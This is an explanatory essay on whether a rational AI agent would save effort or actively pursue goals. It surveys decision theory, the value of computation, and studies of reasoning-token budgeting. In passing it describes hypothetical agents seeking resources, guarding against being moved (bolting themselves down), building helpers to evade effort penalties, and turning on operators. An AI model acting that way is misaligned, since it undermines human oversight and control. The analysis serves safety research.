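# Whether a rational artificial agent would minimise computation and action, or pursue goals actively

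## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Examples include a robot that sorts parcels and a language model that books travel or writes software for someone. Writers disagree about what a rational agent would do. Some expect it to save computation, energy and effort, and so to do little. Others expect it to pursue its goal actively and gather whatever resources would help. The answer matters for safety because a machine that tends to do little is safer than one that always has a use for more electricity, money or control.

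Stanisław Lem expressed the view that a rational agent would do little in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in a passage that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reprints. Lem's dull machines obey, but a smart one "will first consider which is more worth its while", the task or some way out of it, and picks whichever is easier. *The Lazy Market Hypothesis*, an essay on financial markets, makes a similar case. It argues that "the rational agent is the lazy agent" because, once labour, capital, risk and thought all have a price, chasing a perfect result costs more than it returns.

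AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines an argument for the active view. According to this argument, an agent that wants things to go a certain way has a reason to control anything that would help it influence the result, which could in principle mean every resource in the universe. The argument excludes agents that are easy to satisfy and agents that care only about the near future.

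The two views are less opposed than they look. "As little as it can" might mean as little as possible whether or not the agent reaches its goal, or as little as possible while still reaching it. The second is ordinary efficiency, which nobody on the active side denies. A courier who takes the shortest route is efficient whether she then goes home or picks up another parcel, and the dispute is about what she does with the time she saved. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues similarly that a software agent that removes every conceivable risk from a trivial task has ignored the resources its own deliberation uses, but that economising "is not the same as always doing less", because some tasks are hard and need exhaustive work.

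### Rational agents and their goals

Most decision theorists use "rational" in a fairly thin sense, to describe an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the value to the agent of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Utility here usually measures the agent's preferences, which need not be selfish or concern pleasure or money.

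The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the three outcomes exactly as before, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. To predict whether an agent will take on a burden, one therefore has to know how much it dislikes the burden compared with everything else at stake, not just that it dislikes it.

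The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also called *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It discusses four challenges to the theory, none of which concerns the effort that computation or action requires: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

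*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, defines a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility at every instant. It observes that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Herbert Simon had argued long before that real agents satisfice, meaning that they settle for solutions that are good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds on Simon's argument by describing an agent as continually choosing how much computation, information, money and human attention to use, and how much risk to accept, in deciding what to do.

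Utility attaches to outcomes, and actions are valuable because of the outcomes they lead to. The same distinction applies to goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking, so she stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers. Those steps are instrumental. Giving up smoking may be instrumental too, if she does it for her health, and health may in turn serve some further goal, until the chain reaches something she wants for its own sake.

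### Three ways of doing little

For an agent, doing little can mean computing little, acting little or using little energy, and reducing one of these often increases another.

Computing for longer can let an agent act less. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze showed this for small robots in *Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning* (2020). Their planner samples points on a floor plan, connects those the robot can travel between, and searches the resulting network for a short path. More samples give a shorter path but take longer to process. The total energy is the energy per metre times the path length, plus the computer's power times the computing time. Computing energy hardly matters on a large vehicle, but it does on a tiny one. For a toy-sized car with a one-watt processor, one more second of computing uses as much energy as driving another 1.1 metres. For a small flying vehicle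 with a 7.5-watt computer, it uses as much as flying another 15.3 metres.

So the robot that computes least travels furthest, the robot that travels least computes most, and the robot that uses the least energy stops planning somewhere in between and accepts a longer route. Sudhakar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that stops when it estimates that more computing would cost more energy than the shorter path would save. In one representative experiment on the floor plans of MIT buildings, it beat the average result of planning to the maximum 90.6% of the time when a second of computing cost as much as one metre of movement, and 99.7% of the time when it cost as much as three metres or more. (Estimating when to stop also takes computing, and the algorithm has to keep that overhead below the savings.)

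Acting can also save thinking. Suppose an agent faces a calculation that would take 100 hours on its present machine, which draws 200 watts. If it buys a machine that is ten times as fast but draws 3,000 watts, the calculation takes ten hours. The agent has acted more in order to think for less time, but its energy use for the calculation has risen from 20 kilowatt-hours to 30, and the number of operations has not changed. To reduce the number of operations, the agent would do better to ask somebody who knows the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. He also mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

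Proposals to make AI lazy have to choose which of these quantities to penalise. Jon Garcia, in a comment on Henage's *Laziness in AI* (2022), suggested separate penalties on the physical energy needed to reach a goal and the computation needed to plan for it. His example is an AI that values smiling faces. It could speak friendly words to people or wire up their facial muscles, and a penalty on energy would favour the words. A penalty on computation would favour whatever plan the AI could work out quickly, which might not be the one that uses less energy.

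All three quantities measure what an agent puts in rather than how much it changes. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, points out that a smarter and better-resourced agent gets far more done with the same effort. Low effort therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect, since such an agent might be able to start a factory with one short command.

### Two kinds of cost

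The walker with the umbrella minds carrying it, even if she has nothing else to do with her hands. This is an intrinsic cost, one that the agent dislikes for its own sake. Suppose instead that she doesn't mind the umbrella but needs both hands for a ladder. Then carrying it has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the resource it takes up, in this case a hand.

The difference matters greatly for an artificial agent. For example, a warehouse robot has just put away its last crate and has a full battery. In this hypothetical case, a correctly placed crate is worth 100 units of utility, and the robot is 99% sure that it placed this one correctly. Going back to check, and to fix any mistake, would use a tenth of the battery and raise the probability to 99.9%, so the check is worth 0.9 units.

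If the robot's utility function subtracts one unit for each tenth of the battery used, checking lowers its expected utility, so it rests. Without that penalty, and with no other use for the battery, the robot loses nothing by checking, so it goes back. It will keep checking as long as another look raises the probability at all. Bostrom describes the same behaviour in an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps testing whether it has succeeded and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

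Another robot has no penalty for using energy, but it has a delivery tomorrow for which a tenth of the battery is worth two units. It skips the check and sits still, just like the robot with the penalty. A free recharge would tell them apart. With tomorrow's delivery covered, the robot that was saving its battery would go and check the crate. The robot with the penalty would stay where it is, because a fuller battery doesn't reduce the penalty for using energy.

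If using energy matters only because it leaves less for other uses, the robot has a reason to rest only when it could put the energy to a more valuable use later, and it must then return to work to do so. It can rest for good only when no further use of the energy serves its goal. Even then, expected utility theory does not require rest. If the robot is certain about the crate and has no other task, sitting still and driving in circles have the same expected utility, so it may do either.

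The same distinction weakens the argument from markets. The rule in *the Lazy Market Hypothesis* is to stop spending effort when the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. An agent that minimises effort and one that actively pursues goals could both follow this rule. How early each stops depends on what the next unit of effort would bring and what else the agent could do with it. The essay praises unspent effort largely because it leaves an agent free to adapt when conditions change, and losing that freedom is an opportunity cost.

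One reason people expect an AI to have an intrinsic dislike of effort is that familiar minds have one. Bostrom grants that an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, might well have motives concerning energy expenditure, as well as food, injury and offspring, but he argues that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of these. Designers could add such a concern deliberately. Henage proposed making half of an AI's utility at any time depend on its not exceeding a set amount of work in the next hour, so that it would secure 50% of its total utility in the first idle hour and 75% by the end of the second. *Lazy AI* proposes a reward of 1 when the goal is complete and the system is passive, and 0 otherwise. Both proposals add a preference for rest to the utility function by hand, which implies that rationality alone would not produce it.

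### Why rationality does not settle the goal

Expected utility theory takes an agent's preferences as given and specifies how to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The idea goes back to David Hume, who wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In Berfrois's interpretation, he meant that our ends come from our passions and we use reason to work out how to reach them.

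Bostrom extends the idea to machines in his orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Bostrom deliberately states his thesis in terms of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than that. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. The man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could still plan brilliantly.

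Philosophers still disagree about whether practical rationality consists only of reasoning about means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* makes clear. Someone who thinks that some goals are themselves irrational could call a superintelligence irrational for being idle, or for making paperclips. But that judgement would not help much in predicting what the machine does.

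In the thinner sense, an agent whose final goal is to stay still can be fully rational, because doing nothing is the best means to its end. But depending on how the goal is worded, the agent may still have reason to act. An agent that wants never to move will stay still, while one that wants as many motionless hours as possible over the next ten years might first bolt itself to the floor, in case somebody comes to take it away. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

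We can't say whether a rational agent would do little without knowing what it wants, what else it could do with its resources, and whether "little" refers to computation, action or both.

### What could count as evidence

Given a utility function, a set of options and the penalty for each, a proof can show that resting is best, or that gathering resources is best for most goals of a certain kind. Such a proof cannot show which utility function a real system has, or whether any utility function fits the system's behaviour well.

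Experiments can test part of this. A researcher can hold a task fixed, vary the penalty for thinking or acting, and record what a trained agent does. One usable design is the free recharge, in which the agent gets more of a resource than it could ever need and the researcher checks whether it still limits its use. If it does, it isn't saving the resource for something better, though the saving may be a habit left over from training rather than anything worth calling a dislike. The result applies to the system tested and may not hold for the next model, which may have been trained differently. Results from people and animals are harder still to apply to artificial agents, because people and animals evolved with bodies to feed.

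Observing AI systems in ordinary use reveals behaviour that no experimenter thought to test, under real budgets and pressures, but the causes are hard to separate. A language model that stops early may have reached its operator's limit, may have learned in training that short answers are well received, or may have had nothing useful left to do. Incident reports also skew the record towards active behaviour, since they cover agents that break into servers but usually not agents that finish their work and stop.

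## Models that charge an agent for thinking

Standard expected utility theory assumes that working out the best option takes no effort. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, drop that assumption and introduce the problem with a quiz. A contestant sees a number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $1,000 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong, or pass and take $1. If thinking took no effort, nobody would pass, since anyone can settle the question by trying every possible divisor. But many people without a computer would pass on all but the simplest numbers.

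Suppose she thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, and can put a dollar price on her thinking. A blind guess is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, so passing beats it by a dollar. A full test that always gives the right answer and costs C is worth 1,000 − C, which beats passing when C is below 999. A quick test that is right 90% of the time and costs c is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 − c = 800 − c. It beats passing when c is below 799, and it beats the full test when C − c exceeds 200.

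If the full test costs $100 and the quick one $20, she should run the full test. If they cost $500 and $100, she should run the quick one and accept a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If they cost $1,500 and $900, she should pass. Her best choice changes with the price of thinking, even though her goal stays the same. The statistician I. J. Good drew this conclusion in 1952, in a line that Halpern and Pass quote: "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

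How much thinking is worth also depends on what she believes beforehand. Halpern and Pass point out that always answering "not prime" does very well if the number is drawn at random from those below 2^40 (about a trillion), because fewer than 4% of them are prime. With the quiz's payoffs, that answer earns about $925 on average with no thinking, so even a perfect test is worth at most $75.

In their general model, the agent chooses an algorithm instead of an answer. Each algorithm has a complexity, which might stand for its running time, memory use, size or how hard it is to find. The agent's utility depends on both the result and the complexity, and the agent picks the algorithm with the highest expected utility. If the number is 91, the best algorithm is the one that prints "not prime" at once, because it is correct and takes almost no time. But the contestant can't knowingly pick it, because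 she doesn't know that it is correct. Halpern and Pass therefore allow an agent to be uncertain about mathematical facts. It can, for example, assign a probability of two-thirds to an algorithm being right or finishing in time.

### The value of computation

A contestant who tries divisors one at a time can stop after any of them. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for choosing well when thinking has a price, and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a quantity, the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. It is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, minus what the thinking costs:

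VOC(x, b) = E[utility of the action chosen after computing] − expected utility of the action the agent would choose now − E[cost of the computing]

Here b is the agent's current beliefs and x is a computation it could perform next. The gain and the cost both include those of any computations the agent would perform after x. Stopping has a value of 0. The agent should perform the most valuable computation as long as its value is positive. Otherwise, it should stop and take the action that looks best given its current beliefs. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses the same stopping rule. Horvitz and colleagues (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, had arrived at much the same quantity, the increase in utility minus the cost of the additional computation.

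Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, worked out how much computing this rule permits. Their agent chooses among options of uncertain value and can first run simulations of them, each at a cost of c. It maximises

E[max_i μ_i − cN]

where N is the number of simulations it runs and μ_i is the expected utility of option i once it has run them. They proved that, on average, the best policy runs no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the prime-number quiz at even odds, knowing the answer for certain is worth $999 more than passing. A contestant who pays $1 per step should therefore take at most 999 steps on average. If the price falls to a cent, the ceiling rises to 99,900 steps, and as the price approaches zero the ceiling disappears.

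They found a stricter limit for a simpler choice, between one option with a known success rate λ and another whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs c, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ at 0.5, the limit is 22 simulations when c is 0.01 and 247 when c is 0.001. Anyone who expects a rational AI to think little because thinking is costly has to assume that thinking will stay costly, but computing has become much cheaper over the decades.

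A rational agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues show this with an example in which one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, at a cost per simulation. If that cost is low enough, it should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start, and it can't recover what it has spent, so another simulation is worth exactly as much as the first. If the results keep cancelling out, the total cost can exceed any limit. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length, and the agent eventually stops with probability one.

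An agent can also think too little by looking only one step ahead. Suppose one option is known to succeed 70% of the time, and the agent knows nothing about the other, so it expects a 50% success rate. After s successes in n simulations of the unknown option, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single simulation can change the agent's choice, and an agent that considers simulations one at a time will run none. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, a gain of 0.05 over the known option. This happens one time in three, so planning for two simulations gains about 0.017 on average. If the model deducts 0.001 for each simulation, the expected deduction is only 0.0015, because the agent abandons the plan when the first simulation fails. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends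 computing, the best policy computes too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. An agent that stops early may therefore be bad at estimating what more thought would bring.

The formula works the same way whatever makes computing costly. As with the warehouse robot's battery, an intrinsic dislike of computing remains even when the processor would otherwise be idle, but an opportunity cost falls to zero if the processor and electricity have no other use and delay does no harm. An agent that faces only an opportunity cost should then keep computing as long as more thought might improve its choice. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a related piece of lore among decision theorists, sometimes called Good's principle, that a rational agent never turns down free information because at worst it ends up where it started. On this view, apparent exceptions involve a hidden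 cost of learning.

### Charging for computation and limiting it

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) traces two ways of including computation in the theory of choice to two game theorists. Ariel Rubinstein charged agents for computing. Abraham Neyman did not, but limited how much they could compute by modelling each agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and therefore a fixed memory.

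Charging for computation and limiting it can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that the quiz contestant has an hour on a fast computer. If she pays by the minute, she stops when another minute is worth less than its price. If the hour is free and she can't use it for anything else, she has no reason to stop early while her answer might be wrong. Ordinary computer programs run under limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* observes that an operating system imposes these from outside, without assessing whether continuing is worth the resources. The paper lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of AI agents in use, and proposes making budgets a basic part of how such agents work.

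The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. Halpern and colleagues note that a suitable charge for each internal state will lead an agent to choose an automaton of any given size. A limit can also act like a charge. If the contestant has one free hour for ten numbers, each minute on one number is a minute she can't spend on the others, so every minute has an opportunity cost unless the hour is more than enough for all ten.

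Limiting agents' computation can change which actions they take without making them less active, as Neyman's result on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds and can compute without limit, betrayal is the only equilibrium strategy. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* reports Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when both players are automata with fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

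Halpern and colleagues give an example in which a very simple agent is also an active one. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions switch with a probability of 0.001 per round, and the agent gets a noisy signal about them only when it takes the risky action. An agent that always knew the conditions would average 0.5 per round, and one that always played safe would get 0. In their experiments, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15. These automata play safe in only one of their states, and from that state they return to the risky action at random intervals to check whether conditions have improved.

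### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of computation also takes computation. An agent deciding whether to think for another minute has to think about that decision, and perhaps about how long to spend on it, and so on without end. This is the regress problem. Russell and Subramanian encounter it when they interpret Good's type II rationality for a chess program, which has to find the sequence of look-ahead calculations that leads to the best move within its time limit. Choosing the best sequence is often harder than choosing a move, and it uses some of the same limited time.

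They also consider a looser standard, which requires only that an agent eventually reach the choice that was right when it began to think. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose its move.

Their own answer is bounded optimality, which is the property of running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. The designer compares whole programs by how well they do and doesn't ask whether each step of thought was worth taking. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, write the definition in this form:

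π* = argmax over π in Π_M of Σ p(q) V(π, q)

Π_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, p(q) is the probability of environment q, and V(π, q) is the utility of what happens when program π runs in q. The program gets a short time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't produced an action by then, a default action takes place and the program keeps computing.

This deals with the regress because the same clock runs while the program thinks about chess and while it decides how long to think. A program that spends too long on that decision moves late and scores badly. The best program might contain a crude rule, such as always looking four moves ahead, if a cleverer rule would use more time than it saved. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing its doctoral students, and conclude, as he does, that the best procedure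 may be neither elegant nor illuminating. The robot planner in the previous section works under the same constraint.

Finding the best program still takes computation. A designer can do this search once, before the agent starts running, and the agent can use the result in everything it does. An agent that rewrites its own program must do the search itself, using computation while it runs, so part of the problem remains.

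Bounded optimality gives an agent no general reason to compute little. The machine is fixed, and leaving it idle doesn't increase utility unless the utility function counts electricity or wear. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent, ignores how much computation it requires. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent built to this design "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

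### Departing from a default

A contestant who has to answer at once still says something, and what she says depends on her habits or first impressions. Her default policy is what she does when she spends nothing on deciding. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, built a model around this idea. The agent begins with probabilities p0(a) of taking each action a. By thinking, it can change them to new probabilities p(a), and it pays more the further it moves them. It chooses p to maximise

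Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p0(a)]

The expression to the left of the minus sign is expected utility. The sum to the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. The price of each unit of divergence is 1/β, so thinking is cheap when β is large. The solution is

p(a) = p0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent makes an action more likely than it was by default if its utility is high, but it rarely becomes certain of choosing the best one.

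An agent might have two actions, one with a utility of 1 and the other with a utility of 0. By default, it takes the better action 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. At β = 1, the better action gets a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the other gets 0.9, so the agent chooses the better action about 23% of the time. At β = 5, the better action's weight rises to 0.1 × e^5 ≈ 14.8, and the agent chooses it about 94% of the time.

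| β | Chance of choosing the better action | Cost of thinking | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.23 | 0.77 |

At β = 1 the agent could make certain of choosing the better action, but the penalty for that much thinking would be about 2.3, more than twice what the action is worth. It does better to shift its habits a little and stop there. The total penalty is higher at β = 5 than at β = 1, even though the penalty per unit of thinking is lower, because the agent thinks much more.

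Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from two requirements on the cost of narrowing down the possibilities. The cost of narrowing them in two steps should equal the sum of the two steps' costs, and reaching a less probable result should cost more. Only a logarithm of the probability meets both requirements. For example, narrowing eight equally likely possibilities to one costs three times as much as narrowing two to one.

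The motivation for the model comes from physics. Pushing a single gas molecule into one half of its box takes a small amount of work and fixes one bit of information: which half the molecule is in. Turning a train to face north also fixes one bit but takes far more work. The work needed to fix a bit can thus depend heavily on the physical system that carries it, and in the model β sets the amount of work per bit.

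The mathematics doesn't require the default to be rest. In the limit where β approaches 0, the agent can't think at all and simply acts on p0. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, call p0 an "initial default policy" and reach the same result that an agent keeps it when only saving computation matters. If that default is to run about, the agent runs about instead of standing still.

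Suppose the agent in the table controls a conveyor belt. By default it keeps the belt running 90% of the time, but today it would be better to stop the belt because the crates are full. Without thinking, the agent stops the belt 10% of the time. At β = 1 it does so about a quarter of the time, and it becomes reliable only when the penalty for thinking is small. In this case, the less the agent computes, the more it runs the belt. If the default were reversed and crates were waiting to be moved, the agent would have to think in order to start the belt.

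Halpern and Pass discuss a real example of a default, an arrangement that continues unless a person decides otherwise. When Harvard University offered its professors new health-care options, older faculty who already had a plan chose them much less often than new faculty did. Halpern and Pass explain that this could be rational, because comparing plans takes effort and someone who is reasonably happy with her plan may judge that the comparison isn't worth it. If she decides not to compare them, she keeps her current plan and goes on paying any premiums.

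Charging an AI for computation does not necessarily make it passive. The charge favours whatever the system would do without much thought, which depends on its design or training. A system trained to carry out tasks could well carry on with its task by default. The charge would then also discourage it from checking whether the task still makes sense or whether a smaller step would do. To make a system inactive this way, a designer would also have to give it an inactive default.

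The divergence is a simplified measure of the resources that thinking uses. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat it as one special case in a much wider family of cost functions. The resource could be calories, electricity, time or the number of comparisons in a search, and the amount used depends on the method as well as the result. Finding one name in an alphabetical list of a million takes up to a million comparisons if the agent starts at the top, but about 20 if it keeps halving the list, although both methods remove the same uncertainty. They suggest that the divergence may measure the minimum resources that any method would need. The percentages in the table therefore depend on an idealised measure. The point about defaults still holds, because an agent that uses no resources keeps its initial probabilities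 under any of these cost functions.

### Agents that budget their own computation

By 2024, researchers had begun to apply these ideas to language models, which can produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually measure this reasoning in reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while working towards an answer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) traces how the idea of the value of computation passed from models of human thought into work on training language models. It also stresses that a computation can be valuable because it makes later computations possible, which the agent that looked only one step ahead failed to take into account.

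*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses κ for the cost of one more unit of thought and points out that a person and a model could expect the same improvement from another step but value it differently. A person who gives up quickly may have judged that more work would bring little. The paper proposes measuring what a model gains from continuing by randomly varying the reasoning budget while keeping the model and the question the same.

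*MetaCtrl* (2026) applies the stopping rule to overthinking, where a model goes on reasoning to no purpose. It describes this as a failure to detect that the expected benefit of another step no longer justifies the computation. The paper adds a separate controller that monitors the reasoning and decides whether the model should continue, change direction or stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already contain the information needed for such decisions, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. When they changed the sampling method and trained models on the results, accuracy and efficiency both improved on several mathematical benchmarks.

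*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven reasoning models account for opportunity cost by giving them whole exams. A single question can't test this, because tokens saved on it can't be used on another question. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values, and a single budget of reasoning tokens covered the whole exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions, and were prompted to maximise their total score. An agent that followed the value of computation would use its tokens where they were likely to earn the most points.

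The number of points a question was worth had little effect on how many tokens the models used on it. When the researchers assigned point values at random, the correlation between value and tokens used was 0.00 in the 5-question exams, 0.04 with 10 questions and 0.11 with 20. A question's position in the exam mattered more. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between position and tokens used was −0.17 in the shortest exams and −0.48 in the longest, with models using fewer tokens on later questions. In the 20-question exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on about eight questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on fewer than five. When instructed to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards the more valuable questions.

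These models mostly started at the top and worked down until the budget ran low, which looks like a default policy that the stated points hardly changed. They were neither saving computation nor spending it in the way that best served their goal. The five open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger systems may budget better. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, which the researchers ran through DeepSeek's own service, showed the same weakness.

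Other researchers have studied when an agent should stop computing if its decision to compute affects more than one answer. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Hammar and colleagues that, for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, the threshold for stopping does not depend on how many rounds remain. The paper studies a different use of computation, which is widening the range of hypotheses a learner can consider. The benefit accumulates over all later decisions, so an agent has more reason to do this when it has many decisions left.

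Better budgeting can also lead an agent to compute more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing before doing it. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent did better than agents without that step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it used more of its token allowance. It also kept improving at larger budgets, where the simpler agents often levelled off. An allowance limits token use without penalising it, so an agent that has found something useful to do with its remaining tokens has no reason to leave them unused.

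## Agents that dislike effort or want only a limited result

Instead of giving an agent a token allowance, a designer could write a dislike of effort into its utility function, like the penalty that kept the warehouse robot from going back to its crate. A simple model illustrates how much work such an agent would do. Reaching a goal is worth V, and x units of effort reach it with probability 1 − exp(−kx), where k measures how effective the effort is. Each unit of effort has an intrinsic cost of c. The agent's expected utility is then

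V(1 − exp(−kx)) − cx

When k is 0.1, each unit of effort removes about 9.5% of the remaining chance of failure, so later units achieve less than earlier ones. The agent should stop when a little more effort would gain only as much as it costs, which happens when kV exp(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives the best amount of effort:

x* = (1/k) ln(kV/c)

If kV is no greater than c, even the first bit of effort costs more than it gains, and the agent does nothing.

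| Value of the goal (V) | Effectiveness (k) | Cost per unit (c) | Best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 46 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 90% |

With k at 0.1 and c at 1, the agent puts about 46 units of effort into a goal worth 1,000 and ignores a goal worth 10. If c, the penalty per unit of effort, falls to 0.1, the larger goal gets 69 units and the smaller one gets 23. Every further tenfold fall in c adds 23 units to each, so total effort grows without limit as c approaches zero. The agent therefore does more as the penalty falls, even though it still dislikes effort.

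A more capable lazy agent may do less for each goal but pursue many more goals. When k rises to 1, the agent spends only about seven units of effort on the larger goal, but it now puts some effort into the smaller goal too, as it would into any other goal worth more than 1.

On If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly that someone can be too lazy to start on a goal and still want it. They ask people who claim to have no vast ambitions to imagine a genie that reliably grants wishes and lists the side effects, and then ask whether those people would consider wiping out malaria.

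### Getting something else to do the work

Suppose an agent that minimises its own effort has a job that takes one unit of effort a day for 1,000 days. It could instead spend 50 units today building a machine that does the job. The agent would build the machine because doing so saves 950 units.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. They add that even someone who doesn't hate work, but does whatever gets the job done and then stops, might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

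In this model, a machine might also work harder than the lazy agent that built it. For the goal worth 1,000, the agent stops after 46 units of effort and accepts a 1% chance of failure. If the agent doesn't mind the machine's effort, c is zero for that effort, and the agent has no reason to let the machine stop at a 99% chance of success.

This depends on whose effort the utility function counts. If it counts the machine's effort the same as the agent's own, using the machine takes 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 units, so the agent does the job itself for 1,000. It would still build a machine that needed less than 0.95 units a day, but that would be ordinary efficiency, because it would reduce the total effort. Deciding which effort to count is hard. A designer could easily measure one machine's effort, but the agent might also hire people, start a business or persuade a user to write a program. The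 utility function would need a rule for how much of everyone's later effort the agent had caused.

The choice also depends on whether the agent discounts the future, giving less weight to later effort. If each day counts for 1% less than the day before, 1,000 days of work weigh about as much as 100 units today, so the agent still builds the machine. At 2% a day, the two options are almost equal. At 5%, the daily work weighs only 20 units, so the agent does it by hand.

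Henage's proposal discounts the future much more steeply, since it puts half of the AI's utility on the next hour. EGI, a commenter on Henage's post, similarly suggested that a strong preference for the present might prevent long-term plotting and make an AI that was going to turn on its operators do so too early.

But discounting only rules out helpers that take a lot of effort to build. Even at a discount rate of 5% a day, the agent would build a machine that took less than 20 units of effort, and a more capable agent could presumably build the same machine with less. Henage's penalty also applies only to work above a threshold, so an agent could avoid it by building its helper slowly.

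### Whether laziness would last

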